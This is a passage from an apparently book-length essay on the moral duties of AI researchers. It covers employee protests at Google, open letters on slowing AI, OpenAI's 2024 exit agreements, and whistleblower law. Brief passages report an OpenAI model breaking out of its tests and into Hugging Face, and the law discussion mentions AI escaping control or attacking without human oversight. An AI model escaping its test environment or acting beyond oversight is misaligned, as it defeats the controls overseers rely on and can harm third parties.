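She can also give up some of her freedom to choose. Douglas (2011), in *Shadows of science and responsibility*, argues that the more oversight scientists accept, the less responsibility they bear for what follows, but the less say they have over their own research. Hinton wants an independent regulator for AI like the one for medicines in the United States. Companies would have to show it that a model does more good than harm before releasing the model. That would catch a dangerous product, but often only years after someone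 chose to do the research behind it. Until somebody reviews research plans as well, a researcher can show hers to a colleague who studies the dangers. She can do this before the first experiment and agree to drop the project if the colleague finds a risk she can't address.

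## Project Maven and the July 2026 statement: employees acting together

When one researcher drops a dangerous project, her employer can often find someone else to do it. A few hundred researchers who refuse together are much harder to replace. So a researcher who has little power alone may have a duty to help organise a group that would have more. Google employees used this power in 2018 to get their company to give up a military contract. In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of rival AI companies jointly asked the US government for a way to slow AI down, but what they achieved is much less clear.

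### A duty to organise

The philosopher Virginia Held, in *Can a Random Collection of Individuals Be Morally Responsible?* (1970), imagines strangers who watch one subway passenger attack another. None of them could safely stop the attack alone, but together they could easily. Held thinks we can blame them for failing to act together if it was obvious what to do. If it wasn't obvious, she thinks we can still blame them for failing to form a group that could decide. Her second point is more relevant to AI, because researchers who agree about the danger often disagree about the remedy.

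Stephanie Collins explains in *Collectives' Duties and Collectivization Duties* (2013) how such a duty could fall on individuals. A crowd can't have duties, because it has no way of making decisions, and none of its members can have a duty to do something that only a group can do. But each member can have a duty to take steps towards forming a group that could do it. For example, a pretraining researcher who can't slow the AI race by herself can meet with a few worried colleagues to discuss acting together.

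Organising also weakens the excuse that someone else would do the work. That excuse depends on other people's choices being fixed, and an organiser is trying to change them. The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) how much one person's choice can matter. Suppose 100 researchers would each refuse to work on a project if enough others refused first. One needs nobody to go first, the next needs one person, the next needs two, and so on up to 99. The first refuses, the second follows, and so on until all 100 have refused. Now suppose the second researcher needs two people to go first instead of one. The first researcher refuses, nobody follows, and it looks as though the other 99 never cared. If an organiser reassures the second researcher enough to follow the first, the other 98 will refuse too.

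Few real groups are so neatly balanced, and an organiser usually can't see who is waiting for whom. One remedy is a pledge that an outsider keeps secret until an agreed number of people have signed it, so that nobody has to go first. But if too few people would ever join, the organiser risks her career for nothing, so her duty to organise is weak. Iris Marion Young's *Responsibility for Justice* (2011) also suggests that how much people should do about a shared injustice depends partly on their power and privilege. By that standard, a famous scientist with savings has a stronger duty to organise than a new employee whose visa depends on her job.

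A bigger limit is that a group can be wrong, and researchers who organise for a mistaken cause do more harm than one who makes the same mistake alone. Someone who thinks AI will save millions of lives has no duty to help her colleagues slow it down, and may have a duty to organise against them.

### What Google's staff won in 2018

Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse video from drones. SiliconANGLE's *Thousands of Google employees don’t want to help Pentagon wage war* (2018) explains that Google's software picked out images from thousands of hours of footage for people to review. According to Fortune (2018), Google called the contract a test on unclassified images and said the technology was "for non-offensive uses only". That description was probably accurate but incomplete, because analysts look at drone footage partly to find targets. Asaro, who supported the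 protesters, described the aim as helping drones to identify humans.

By early April about 3,100 employees had signed a letter to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and the number later reached nearly 4,000. They asked him to cancel the project and adopt a policy of never building "warfare technology". According to the Software Ethics Casebook, they wrote that the company could not "outsource the moral responsibility of our technologies to third parties". About a dozen employees resigned in May.

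Google decided not to renew the contract. On 7 June it published AI principles, promising not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. It also said it would keep working with the military, as Casilli (2018) notes in *An open letter to tell Google to commit to not weaponizing its technology*. The employees therefore got their first demand and part of their second. Later that year, Google dropped its bid for a $10 billion Pentagon contract because of the principles.

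Other contractors, including Palantir, continued Project Maven without Google. How much the protest achieved therefore depends on what the signers wanted, as it did for George the chemist. It succeeded for those who wanted to avoid helping build weapons themselves, but for those who wanted the Pentagon to stop using AI to analyse drone footage, it achieved a delay at most.

People who support military work can object that a few thousand employees of a private company should not decide how the United States defends itself. The signers can answer that they decided only what Google would do, and that the government was free to hire someone else. This answer becomes weaker as a protest becomes more effective, because if staff at every capable company refused, they would be overruling an elected government.

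In February 2025 Google removed the promise about weapons and surveillance from its principles. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, explained that the world had changed and that American technology companies had a duty to help defend their country (*Google staff urge chief executive to block US military AI use*, The Irish Times, 2026). By then it was harder for employees to respond as they had in 2018. In *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (2026), Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned over Maven, says that Google reacted to the protest by closing many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. A company can withdraw a promise made under pressure once the pressure has gone, so employees who want the promise to last have to stay organised.

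### Google's Pentagon deal in 2026

Early in 2026 the Pentagon pressed AI companies to let it use their models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on keeping limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and the Pentagon labelled it a "supply chain risk" and told defence contractors to stop using its products. More than 600 Google and OpenAI employees signed a joint letter asking their employers to also refuse the Pentagon's terms. OpenAI signed its own deal the same day, according to WrittenlyHub's *600+ Google and OpenAI Employees Just Signed a Joint Letter*.

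Alex Turner, a research scientist at DeepMind, tried a different approach. Turner (2026) writes in *Why I left Google DeepMind* that Google's leaders had learned to withstand petitions and would not mind if 100 ordinary research engineers quit. He thought they would mind losing one of the few people who were hard to replace, so he focused on Jeff Dean. Dean, Google's chief scientist and a leader of its Gemini work, had signed a public pledge in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons. About 250 colleagues signed a private petition asking Dean to act, and Turner got several senior employees to signal that they would back Dean if he confronted Pichai. In Granovetter's terms, Turner was trying to lower one person's threshold. He also used his holidays to write a 25-page proposal for contract terms and oversight, to give Dean something specific to ask for.

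Dean signed a court brief supporting Anthropic, but Turner saw no sign that Dean had threatened to leave. Hassabis asked two senior policy staff to evaluate the proposal, and Turner says they never gave him an answer. Turner can't know everything Dean or Hassabis did in private, so the plan may have come closer to working than he could see.

On 27 April more than 560 employees asked Pichai to refuse all classified military work. About two-fifths worked in Google's AI division and about as many in its cloud business. They argued that a partial ban would not be enough because they couldn't see or stop what the military did with a model on a classified network. They also wrote that "our proximity to this technology creates a responsibility" to prevent its worst uses, according to Financial Express' *‘We call on you, Sundar’* (2026). The number of signatories later grew to about a thousand.

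Google signed the deal anyway. The contract says that the military should not use Google's AI for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but experts told Nolan that this wording does not bind the Pentagon. Gizmodo reports that Google defended the deal by pointing to uses such as logistics, translation and cybersecurity.

Employees had less power than in 2018 for several reasons. Layoffs had made them more worried about their jobs, and managers hoped to replace some of them with AI. OpenAI and xAI had already agreed to similar terms, so Google could say that it was only doing what others did. The government had also just shown what might happen to a company that refused.

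The protests did have some effect. Turner quotes a March New York Times report that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped Maven and might back out again. The court brief that Dean signed added to their doubts. The 2018 protest was thus still affecting Google's business a year after Google withdrew the promise that the protest had won.

In May, DeepMind staff in London tried to form a union that would represent about 1,000 people. Ninety-eight per cent of the union members there who voted supported the bid, but the staff as a whole had not voted. *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the union's demands include an independent ethics body and a right for each employee to refuse projects on moral grounds. That right would let someone like George refuse work he thinks is wrong and keep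 his job, though his employer could still give the project to a colleague.

Turner left because of the deal. Dean left in August, and Turner thinks that was good but notes that no public information connects Dean's departure to the Pentagon. In October two more DeepMind researchers, Sofia Liguori and Andreas Kirsch, resigned over military work. Liguori had joined the company to work on electricity grids (Biddle, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, 2026). A current employee told the BBC that many people who believed in DeepMind's original mission might leave, but that plenty of people at the start of their careers could replace them (BeauHD, *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military*, 2026).

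### The request for a way to slow down

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, employees of competing labs published the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had 1,134 signatures that day and 1,324 by 2 August, when Willison (2026) described it in *Open letters about AI development*. The nonprofits Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI helped organise it, according to Reuters' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*.

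The signers wrote that leading companies might be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then improve faster than people could understand or control it. They said society might need to buy time, but that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to create the technical tools and forms of governance "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

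The signers did not ask any company to slow down now, or say what the tools should be, what would show that it was time to use them, or what the signers would do. The tools would at least have to let each company check that its rivals had slowed down. This may be difficult. In *ModelTalk*, a discussion with Schneider and Sun, Nathan Lambert argues that nobody can measure the frontier.

Some of the signers run the companies that are racing. They include Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and several of its co-founders. Jakub Pachocki and Mark Chen, who lead research at OpenAI, also signed, as did Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief scientist, and Anca Dragan, who heads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. Ilya Sutskever and John Schulman, OpenAI co-founders who have since left for other companies, signed too.

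The people who signed the July 2026 statement don't agree about much else. Micah Carroll of OpenAI thinks the world may soon need a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberately pacing AI would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but signed because he thinks a plan is better than a panicked response to a crisis. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that the organisers were right to keep the wording vague, because fewer people would have signed a stronger statement.

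Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to stop the race to superintelligence, thinks the statement's vagueness misleads people. The statement opens by saying that AI could make the future dramatically better but that this "is not guaranteed". Soares compares this to engineers who disagree about whether a bridge has a 2 per cent or a 90 per cent chance of collapsing, and tell the public that better commutes are not guaranteed. A blunter statement with fifty names might have changed less, but a signer can still say plainly, under her own name, what she thinks the risk is. Seventy-six signers added personal comments, some of them blunt.

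### Warning about what one is building

The obvious objection is that most of the signers have continued to improve the systems they warned about. One of them, Geoff Penington of OpenAI, wrote that he used to wish big improvements in training were easier to find and now half wishes they were harder. In *The Singularity Paradox*, Alberto Romero describes an industry in which each new lab exists to stop an earlier one from winning, although all of them agree that a race between distrustful companies is the worst outcome. A few staff have since resigned over this, most famously Jacob Coxon of Anthropic.

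The usual reply is that no company can safely slow down alone. Rodriguez (2026) explains in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* that a company that holds back loses customers, investors and researchers to its rivals. It isn't hypocritical to want a rule for everyone but not follow it alone, just as people who favour higher taxes don't have to send the government extra money.

The comparison with taxes is too kind to the labs. Someone who pays only the tax she owes isn't endangering anyone, while the signers say that their own industry might be. They are more like a factory owner who asks for a ban on dumping poison in the river but keeps dumping it because his competitors do. He may have a point about his competitors, but he should at least dump as little as he can while staying in business. Rodriguez says OpenAI did something like this when it paused its largest training run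 for a few weeks after finding that its new model, Astra, was extremely good at hacking. So a company can survive a short pause, even if a long one would ruin it. Outside testers later told OpenAI that they couldn't tell whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

The reply is also a better defense of companies than of individuals. If a researcher's work is so important that her company would fall behind without it, she is personally speeding up the race she warned about. If her absence would hardly slow the company, it can spare her to work on safety or on ways to verify a slowdown. Either way, competition between labs doesn't by itself explain why she should keep working on pretraining. She needs a further reason, such as the belief that her company is more careful than its rivals and that the world is safer if it stays ahead. Some signers do believe this, but then they have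 to defend that belief.

### What engineers think they can change

*It's about power*, a 2023 study by David Gray Widder and colleagues, helps explain why so few engineers act on their worries. The researchers collected ethical concerns from 115 survey respondents and 21 interviewees on five continents. These concerns ranged from simple bugs to whether their industry should exist at all, and included military uses. Even fairly powerful engineers often couldn't get their concerns resolved, partly because they feared for their own position and partly because their organisations rewarded other things. Widder and colleagues concluded that engineers need help building collective power more than they need help spotting ethical problems.

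For *Dislocated accountabilities in the "AI supply chain"*, Widder and Dawn Nafus interviewed 27 AI engineers about the questions in responsible AI guidelines, such as who might be harmed. Many of the engineers didn't think it was their job to answer these questions, or didn't think they could. They faced the problem of many hands, because modern software consists of parts that many people build separately, and each engineer tended to leave such questions to whoever worked on the system before or after.

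Both studies are small, and neither used a random sample, so they can't show how common these attitudes are. They also describe software and AI engineers in general rather than researchers at frontier labs in 2026, who are paid more and have heard far more about catastrophe.

The signatures on *Pacing the Frontier* are more recent but cruder evidence. Mowshowitz reproduces a count from the evening of 28 July that compares the number of signers at each company with its number of employees listed on LinkedIn.

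| Company | Signers | Employees | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

The 90 per cent of Anthropic's staff who didn't sign were not necessarily unconcerned. Many employees work in sales or administration, and some may not have seen the statement before it appeared. The differences between companies may be more informative. Anthropic attracts people who worry about AI, but its employees also had little reason to fear for their jobs, because its chief executive had signed.

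### Why Maven's signers achieved more

In 2018 Google's parent company, Alphabet, had about 85,000 employees, so the nearly 4,000 people who signed the Maven letter were just under 5 per cent of the workforce. About 4 per cent of staff at the three companies above signed the 2026 statement. The share of staff who signed therefore doesn't explain why the Maven letter won a clear victory and the 2026 statement hasn't.

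| | Maven letter, 2018 | Letter to Pichai, April 2026 | *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Cancel one contract and never build warfare technology | Refuse all classified military work | Support the creation of tools to slow AI |
| Who had to agree | Their own chief executive | Their own chief executive | The US government, and eventually others |
| Cost to signers | Open conflict with their employer | Enough risk that about a third stayed anonymous | Low at OpenAI and Anthropic, which supported the request |
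| Result | Google dropped the contract and made a promise, which it withdrew in 2025 | Google signed the deal | Public attention, but no agreed slowdown by early December |

The Maven signers asked one man to make a single decision, and they could hurt his company if he refused. A reader of Mowshowitz's post argued that employees' open letters work when they pressure the employees' own management. The signers of *Pacing the Frontier* instead addressed a government that doesn't need their labour. In September, according to *ModelTalk*, President Trump called the campaign to slow AI a conspiracy.

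Their employers, on the other hand, hardly needed persuading. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the statement's language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Anthropic endorsed it. Google said only that it was committed to developing AI safely, and Meta declined to comment, according to Gold's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). If a company is happy for its staff to sign something, the request probably doesn't threaten its plans. But because signing carried little risk, chief scientists could sign alongside junior engineers, and a government may listen to a united industry when it would ignore a few dissenters.

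An opinion writer in Deseret News (2026) thought that earlier appeals to slow AI had not made "the slightest difference", but hoped that people inside the labs would get a hearing, and they did get some attention. The statement also let each signer see how many colleagues at rival companies shared her concern, which Schulman gave as his reason for signing. In Granovetter's example, cautious people are waiting to see this kind of shared concern.

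However, the signers did not use their strongest source of power. They could have asked their own employers to let outsiders inspect large training runs, or to promise to slow down if two named rivals did the same. The companies could have started on such measures without waiting for the US government, and the employees could have refused some kinds of work until they did. Such a letter would have been far riskier to sign, and many fewer people would have signed it.

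### Whether signing discharges any responsibility

A researcher whose method made a dangerous model possible contributed just as much whether or not she signed the statement. Signing makes it harder for her to plead ignorance, since she has publicly said that AI development might outrun anyone's ability to control it. The Dresden airmen could say in their defense that nobody had asked for their opinion of the raid.

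Asking for limits on the race can still count in a researcher's favour. On Lepora and Goodin's scale, she shares the race's purpose less than a colleague who wants to win no matter what. How much less depends on what she was willing to give up. One reader of Turner's essay wrote that it is important to notice when people give up nothing to signal a moral principle. The Maven signers, who openly opposed their own management, gave better evidence of their intentions than an Anthropic employee who publicly agreed with her chief executive.

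Signing the statement takes a few minutes and is a first step towards meeting the duty to organise. If Collins is right that people should keep taking steps until a group exists that can act, the signers still have much to do, because no such group exists yet. Leo Szilard's 1945 petition recorded its signers' objections but didn't affect the bombing, and a statement about AI could easily have the same result.

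Turner thinks that people who pledged not to support autonomous weapons, and whose company then sold AI to the military without binding limits, have three honest options. They can explain in public how staying is consistent with the pledge, say they no longer stand by it, or quit. Nobody can hold the signers of *Pacing the Frontier* to account in this way, because they promised nothing. A signer could still promise, for example, to stop working on automated AI research if her company refuses to join a slowdown that its main rivals have accepted.

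Schulman wants the labs to start designing ways to coordinate before the government gets involved. Pretraining researchers are unusually well placed to help because they know what a large training run looks like, and any agreement to slow down will need inspectors who can recognise one that a company is trying to hide.

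## The OpenAI departures of 2024: the duty to warn and the price of speaking

Most of the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* had little to fear from their employers, but researchers who left OpenAI in the spring of 2024 risked losing shares they had already earned. The company threatened to cancel the shares unless they promised never to criticise it. Philosophers have tried to say when employees should speak out despite such risks, but they mostly had in mind companies that sell faulty products or break the law. The people leaving OpenAI were worried about something that hadn't happened and might never happen.

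### Why they left

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher in OpenAI's governance division, quit because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly around the time it would build artificial general intelligence. William Saunders, another researcher, told the US Senate that he resigned because he had lost faith in the company to make responsible decisions by itself (Saunders, 2024). He thought the public and other scientists should help decide how to limit any risk that a company imposes on everyone.

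The best-known departures came in mid-May, when Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike resigned in the same week. They led the superalignment team, which studied how to keep control of AI far more capable than people. *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* (Piper, 2024) reports that Sutskever wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AI, while Leike wrote only "I resigned". After several days of speculation, Leike explained that he was worried the company had moved away from a safety-focused culture. Neowin's *OpenAI reportedly threatened ex-employees of their vested equity if they criticize publicly* also lists Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov among that spring's departures, and reports that the exits led to the end of the team.

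Kokotajlo, Saunders and Leike had stopped trusting the people who would make the important decisions later. In these explanations, they didn't accuse OpenAI of a crime or identify a model that was about to hurt people. Outsiders can't directly inspect that kind of worry, so it matters a great deal how much the person can say about the reasons for it.

### The price of not signing

Piper, a journalist at Vox, had seen the agreement that OpenAI gave to departing staff. It barred them for life from criticising the company, and even mentioning the agreement would break it. Anyone who refused to sign, or signed and then broke the terms, could lose all her vested equity, the shares she had already earned. So outsiders couldn't tell whether a former employee kept quiet because she was content or because she had signed.

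Kokotajlo refused to sign, although his equity was worth nearly $2 million, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. Most people signed. A second report by Vox found that OpenAI had given some people only seven days to decide. When one man declined to sign and went to a lawyer, the company stopped talking about cancelling his shares and instead told him he might not be able to sell them. OpenAI was privately owned, so someone excluded from the share sales it organised had almost no way to sell his shares.

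OpenAI first responded that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and never would. On 18 May, the day after Piper's article, Sam Altman admitted that the exit documents had contained a provision about cancelling equity. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reproduces the post in which he wrote "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Vox then published company documents from April 2023 that Altman had signed, as Business Insider reported. His signature makes it harder to believe that he didn't know, although chief executives often sign documents they haven't read closely.

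On 23 May OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel any vested shares, whether or not they had signed. A spokesperson said the company was "incredibly sorry" that it was only changing the terms now, according to NBC Los Angeles. OpenAI also removed the ban on criticism from its standard paperwork and released former employees from their earlier promises not to criticize it, unless the company had made the same promise in return, as Quartz reported. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) said this freed "a majority" of past employees, which suggests that some were still bound.

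Kokotajlo couldn't have known any of this when he refused. His willingness to lose $2 million is good evidence that he was sincere, since few people would give up that much to spread a worry they didn't have, but it isn't evidence that he was right. The change in terms did let other people speak, though. Fortune (2025) reports that in April 2025 twelve former employees asked a federal judge to hear their views in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and accused the company of betraying its mission. Under the old terms, any of them who had signed would have risked their shares by speaking out.

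### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024 Kokotajlo and twelve others published an open letter to companies building advanced AI. In it, Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, argue that AI companies know a great deal about the dangers of their systems, have little duty to share it, and have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight. Until governments oversee the companies properly, current and former employees are among the few people who can hold them to account. They asked the companies to make four commitments:

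1. Not to make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and not to punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity.
2. To set up an anonymous way for current and former employees to raise concerns with the board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation.
3. To let employees discuss risks openly, including in public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
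4. Not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

The signers limited their fourth and boldest request. They accepted that people should avoid revealing secrets unnecessarily and that, once an adequate anonymous route exists, people should use it first. Until then, they wanted employees to stay free to go to the public.

Eleven of the thirteen signers were current or former OpenAI staff, and the other two were current or former Google DeepMind staff. All four current OpenAI employees signed anonymously. Neel Nanda of DeepMind was the only current employee of either company to sign by name. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and the computer scientist Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

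OpenAI replied that it was proud of its record of providing capable and safe systems. By then it had dropped its threat to equity, which gave its own staff much of what the first request sought. It had also just formed a Safety and Security Committee, but VentureBeat noted that the committee included many OpenAI board members, so it fell short of the independent organisation the signers had in mind.

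A sceptic could fairly complain that the group revealed very little. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* found only one specific complaint in the accompanying news coverage. Kokotajlo said some employees believed that Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in Bing without proper testing. Microsoft denied this at the time. Platformer suggested that confidentiality agreements might explain why the charges seemed so thin. That is plausible, but people can't assess evidence they haven't seen, and someone with nothing to reveal could give the same explanation.

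### When an employee should speak

Employees normally owe their employer some confidentiality. A pretraining researcher learns valuable methods because her colleagues trust her not to pass them on, and disliking a company's strategy doesn't release her from that. The best-known account of when a danger to the public does release an employee comes from the philosopher Richard De George, who developed it in the early 1980s while writing about the Ford Pinto, a small car whose fuel tank could rupture in a rear collision. He thought an employee may go public if:

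1. the company's product or policy will do serious harm to the public;
2. she has reported the danger to her immediate superior; and
3. if her superior did nothing effective, she has tried the other routes inside the company, up to the board.

She has a duty to go public only if two more things are true:

4. she has documents that would convince a reasonable, impartial person that she is right; and
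5. she has good reason to think that going public will bring about the necessary change, and that the chance of success is worth the risk to herself.

De George concluded that Ford's engineers had no duty to go public about the Pinto. By the same reasoning, Kokotajlo had no such duty either, because no document could prove how OpenAI would behave several years later. It isn't even clear that speaking was morally permissible on this account, because De George asks whether the company will do serious harm, and Kokotajlo could say only that it might.

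Sissela Bok made a similar distinction in her essay *Whistleblowing and Professional Responsibility* (1980). She thought a whistleblower needs to point to a concrete risk, not just a sense of foreboding, because otherwise nobody can check the accusation or work out who is responsible. This rule is reasonable for most workplaces, but if an AI catastrophe can happen suddenly, there may never be a time when the danger is both concrete and still preventable.

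One could adapt De George's account by asking what risk the company is imposing now instead of what harm it will do later, since imposing a serious risk can itself be wrong. An employee can sometimes document that risk, for instance with an internal estimate that executives kept from the public. She can also document a broken promise about testing, even when nobody can prove the model is dangerous.

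The requirement to try every internal route first also causes problems at a lab, because a company may release a model before its board next meets. The requirement that the chance of success be worth the personal risk lets a company reduce its employees' duty to speak by punishing them more harshly. OpenAI's exit terms frightened people into silence and, on De George's view, also gave them a better excuse for staying silent. So companies have a moral reason not to use such terms even if nobody who signs them has anything alarming to say.

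The philosopher Michael Davis argued in *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing* (1996) that De George had misunderstood where the duty comes from. Whistleblowers often suffer badly and rarely prevent the harm, so a theory based on preventing harm would give hardly anyone a duty. Davis discusses Roger Boisjoly, an engineer who had warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* in cold weather. After it exploded, he told a presidential commission what had happened. His testimony came too late to save the crew, but most people still count him as a whistleblower. Davis thinks people like him have to speak because their own work would otherwise contribute to serious wrongdoing by their organisation, which may include a cover-up.

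This account fits AI better in one respect, since a researcher may have a duty to speak even if she doubts it will change anything. It also gives the pretraining researcher more responsibility than an accountant who reads the same memo. Leaving doesn't obviously end that responsibility, because the company keeps her methods. But Davis requires a serious wrong, not just a danger, and her belief in it must be justified and true. People who disagree about whether developing frontier AI is reckless will therefore disagree about whether she has any duty to speak.

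Even a researcher with a duty to warn should keep some things secret. If she knows that a model can help someone make a pathogen, she can say so without publishing the instructions it gave. She can also warn people without releasing model weights or most training methods.

### What the law protects in December 2026

The "Right to Warn" signers complained that ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal acts, while many of the risks they feared were not yet regulated. California partly fixed this with SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law.

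This protection covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control that injures someone. Late amendments narrowed the group, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* says it isn't clear who belongs to it. A court could include everyone who works on information security, or only the few people in charge of catastrophic risks. A pretraining researcher probably falls outside the group, even though she may know better than anyone what a new model can do. California would then protect her only if she reports a violation of the law.

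The danger must also threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. It must involve weapons such as biological ones, a crime or cyberattack that the AI commits without meaningful human oversight, or an AI that escapes control. A cyberattack that a person directs doesn't count, however large. The law is especially hard to apply to small chances of enormous harm. A 1 in 10,000 chance that a model kills a million people amounts to 100 expected deaths, but the definition requires a "material" risk, and a court might decide that so small a chance isn't one.

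| Law | Whom it protects | What they can report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | A catastrophic danger, even a legal one | The attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate |
| California, general law | All employees, but not contractors | A violation of any law, including SB 53 | A government agency, a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate |
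| New York, general law | Employees and contractors | A violation of law, or a substantial and specific danger to the public | A supervisor or a public body |
| Illinois, SB 315 (from January 2027) | Employees who raise AI safety concerns | AI safety concerns | An internal channel or the attorney general's hotline |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a bill) | Current and former employees and contractors | A violation of federal law, a security lapse, or a failure to deal with a substantial danger | The federal government, including Congress, or people inside the company |

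New York's new frontier AI law has no whistleblower provisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), but the state's general whistleblower law covers reports of serious danger to even one person. A New York researcher is therefore better protected in some ways than a Californian one. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports that the governor of Illinois signed SB 315 in July 2026. The law will require large developers to run an anonymous reporting channel, give monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and send directors quarterly summaries. California's SB 53 already requires the same things, according to its text on FindLaw, although Davis Wright Tremaine presents the Illinois requirements as going further.

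Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It sets no minimum number of deaths, and LegisLetter's *S. 1792* lists double back pay among its remedies. In late September 2026 Grassley asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, but it was still pending in November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). He and Senator Chris Coons had also proposed nearly identical terms as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In September POGO (2026), a group that monitors the US government, reported that the Senate had voted 50 to 46 on bringing its version of that bill to the floor, which wasn't enough. Congress hadn't passed a defence bill by mid-November.

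Sayidali and colleagues imagine an OpenAI employee who had foreseen that a model might break out of its tests and reach Hugging Face, as happened in July 2026, and had warned the government. They think it is unclear whether existing law would have protected her. A break-in that kills nobody may fall well short of California's threshold, but under the federal bill she would need only a reasonable belief in a substantial and specific danger. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that a separate House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would replace the state laws on frontier AI with federal rules. Employees could lose protection if Congress passed it without whistleblower terms at least as strong as those in the state laws it replaced.

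### A skipped safety test

Suppose a pretraining researcher in California works for a large developer that has publicly promised to test every new model for its ability to help with biological weapons. A week before the release of a new model, she finds a report that seems to use results from an earlier version, and she sees no sign that anyone tested the final one.

She could be wrong. The testers may have run the test on a system she can't see, or the company's rules may allow them to reuse old results. Say she is 70 per cent sure that they skipped the test, and thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the model would have failed it. Then the chance that the company is about to release a model it should have held back is:

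0.7 × 0.05 = 0.035, or 3.5 per cent

That is easily enough to justify asking the head of testing a question, which takes five minutes. It is a weak basis for a public accusation, which would have a 30 per cent chance of being false. She should write down what she saw and when, and talk to a lawyer before copying any files, because taking them could give the company a separate reason to dismiss her.

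If the answer doesn't satisfy her, she can report it internally. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks, so a skipped test may well be illegal. California's general whistleblower law then protects her when she reports it to her manager or to someone with the power to investigate, provided she has reasonable cause to believe the law was broken. She can probably also use the anonymous channel, but if only four people had access to the report, her managers may guess who complained. A monthly update is of little use when the release is a week away, so she should ask for a decision before that date.

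Retaliation is hard to prove. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch. The company said the reason was sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody in her position could prove the real reason. California law helps somewhat. If our researcher loses her job, she has to show only that her report probably contributed to the decision. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway. She could also ask a court to intervene quickly and could recover her legal fees. The state's penalty for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, so a company with more than $500 million in revenue has more to fear from her lawsuit than from the fine.

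She can go to the state attorney general without reporting internally first, and with a week left she may be right to do both at once, with the same protection. She should describe the problem as a breach of the safety framework or a false public statement, because any employee may report either. If the framework lets executives skip the test, the company may have broken no law, and as a pretraining researcher she probably loses her protection. Colleagues on the testing team might still have it, so she should ask whether one of them would make the report. The attorney general may not act in time, and has no clear mandate to step in when a company has broken no law.

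Neither SB 53 nor California's general law lists journalists among the people she can safely report to. If she goes to the press, the company can fire her and may sue her for breaking her confidentiality agreement. But publicity can work much faster than an investigation. OpenAI gave up its exit terms six days after Piper's article appeared. If her managers and the attorney general have both failed to act and she has good evidence that the model is dangerous, going to the press may still be right. She can limit the harm by telling the reporter that the company skipped a test it had promised to run, without revealing the test questions or the model's answers.

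## Jacob Coxon leaves Anthropic, and colleagues who agree with him stay

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, objecting to what the company was trying to build and to the race to build it first. He had no specific finding that other people could check, such as a skipped safety test. Within a day, senior colleagues had publicly agreed with him about the danger, but they stayed at the company.

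### Why he left

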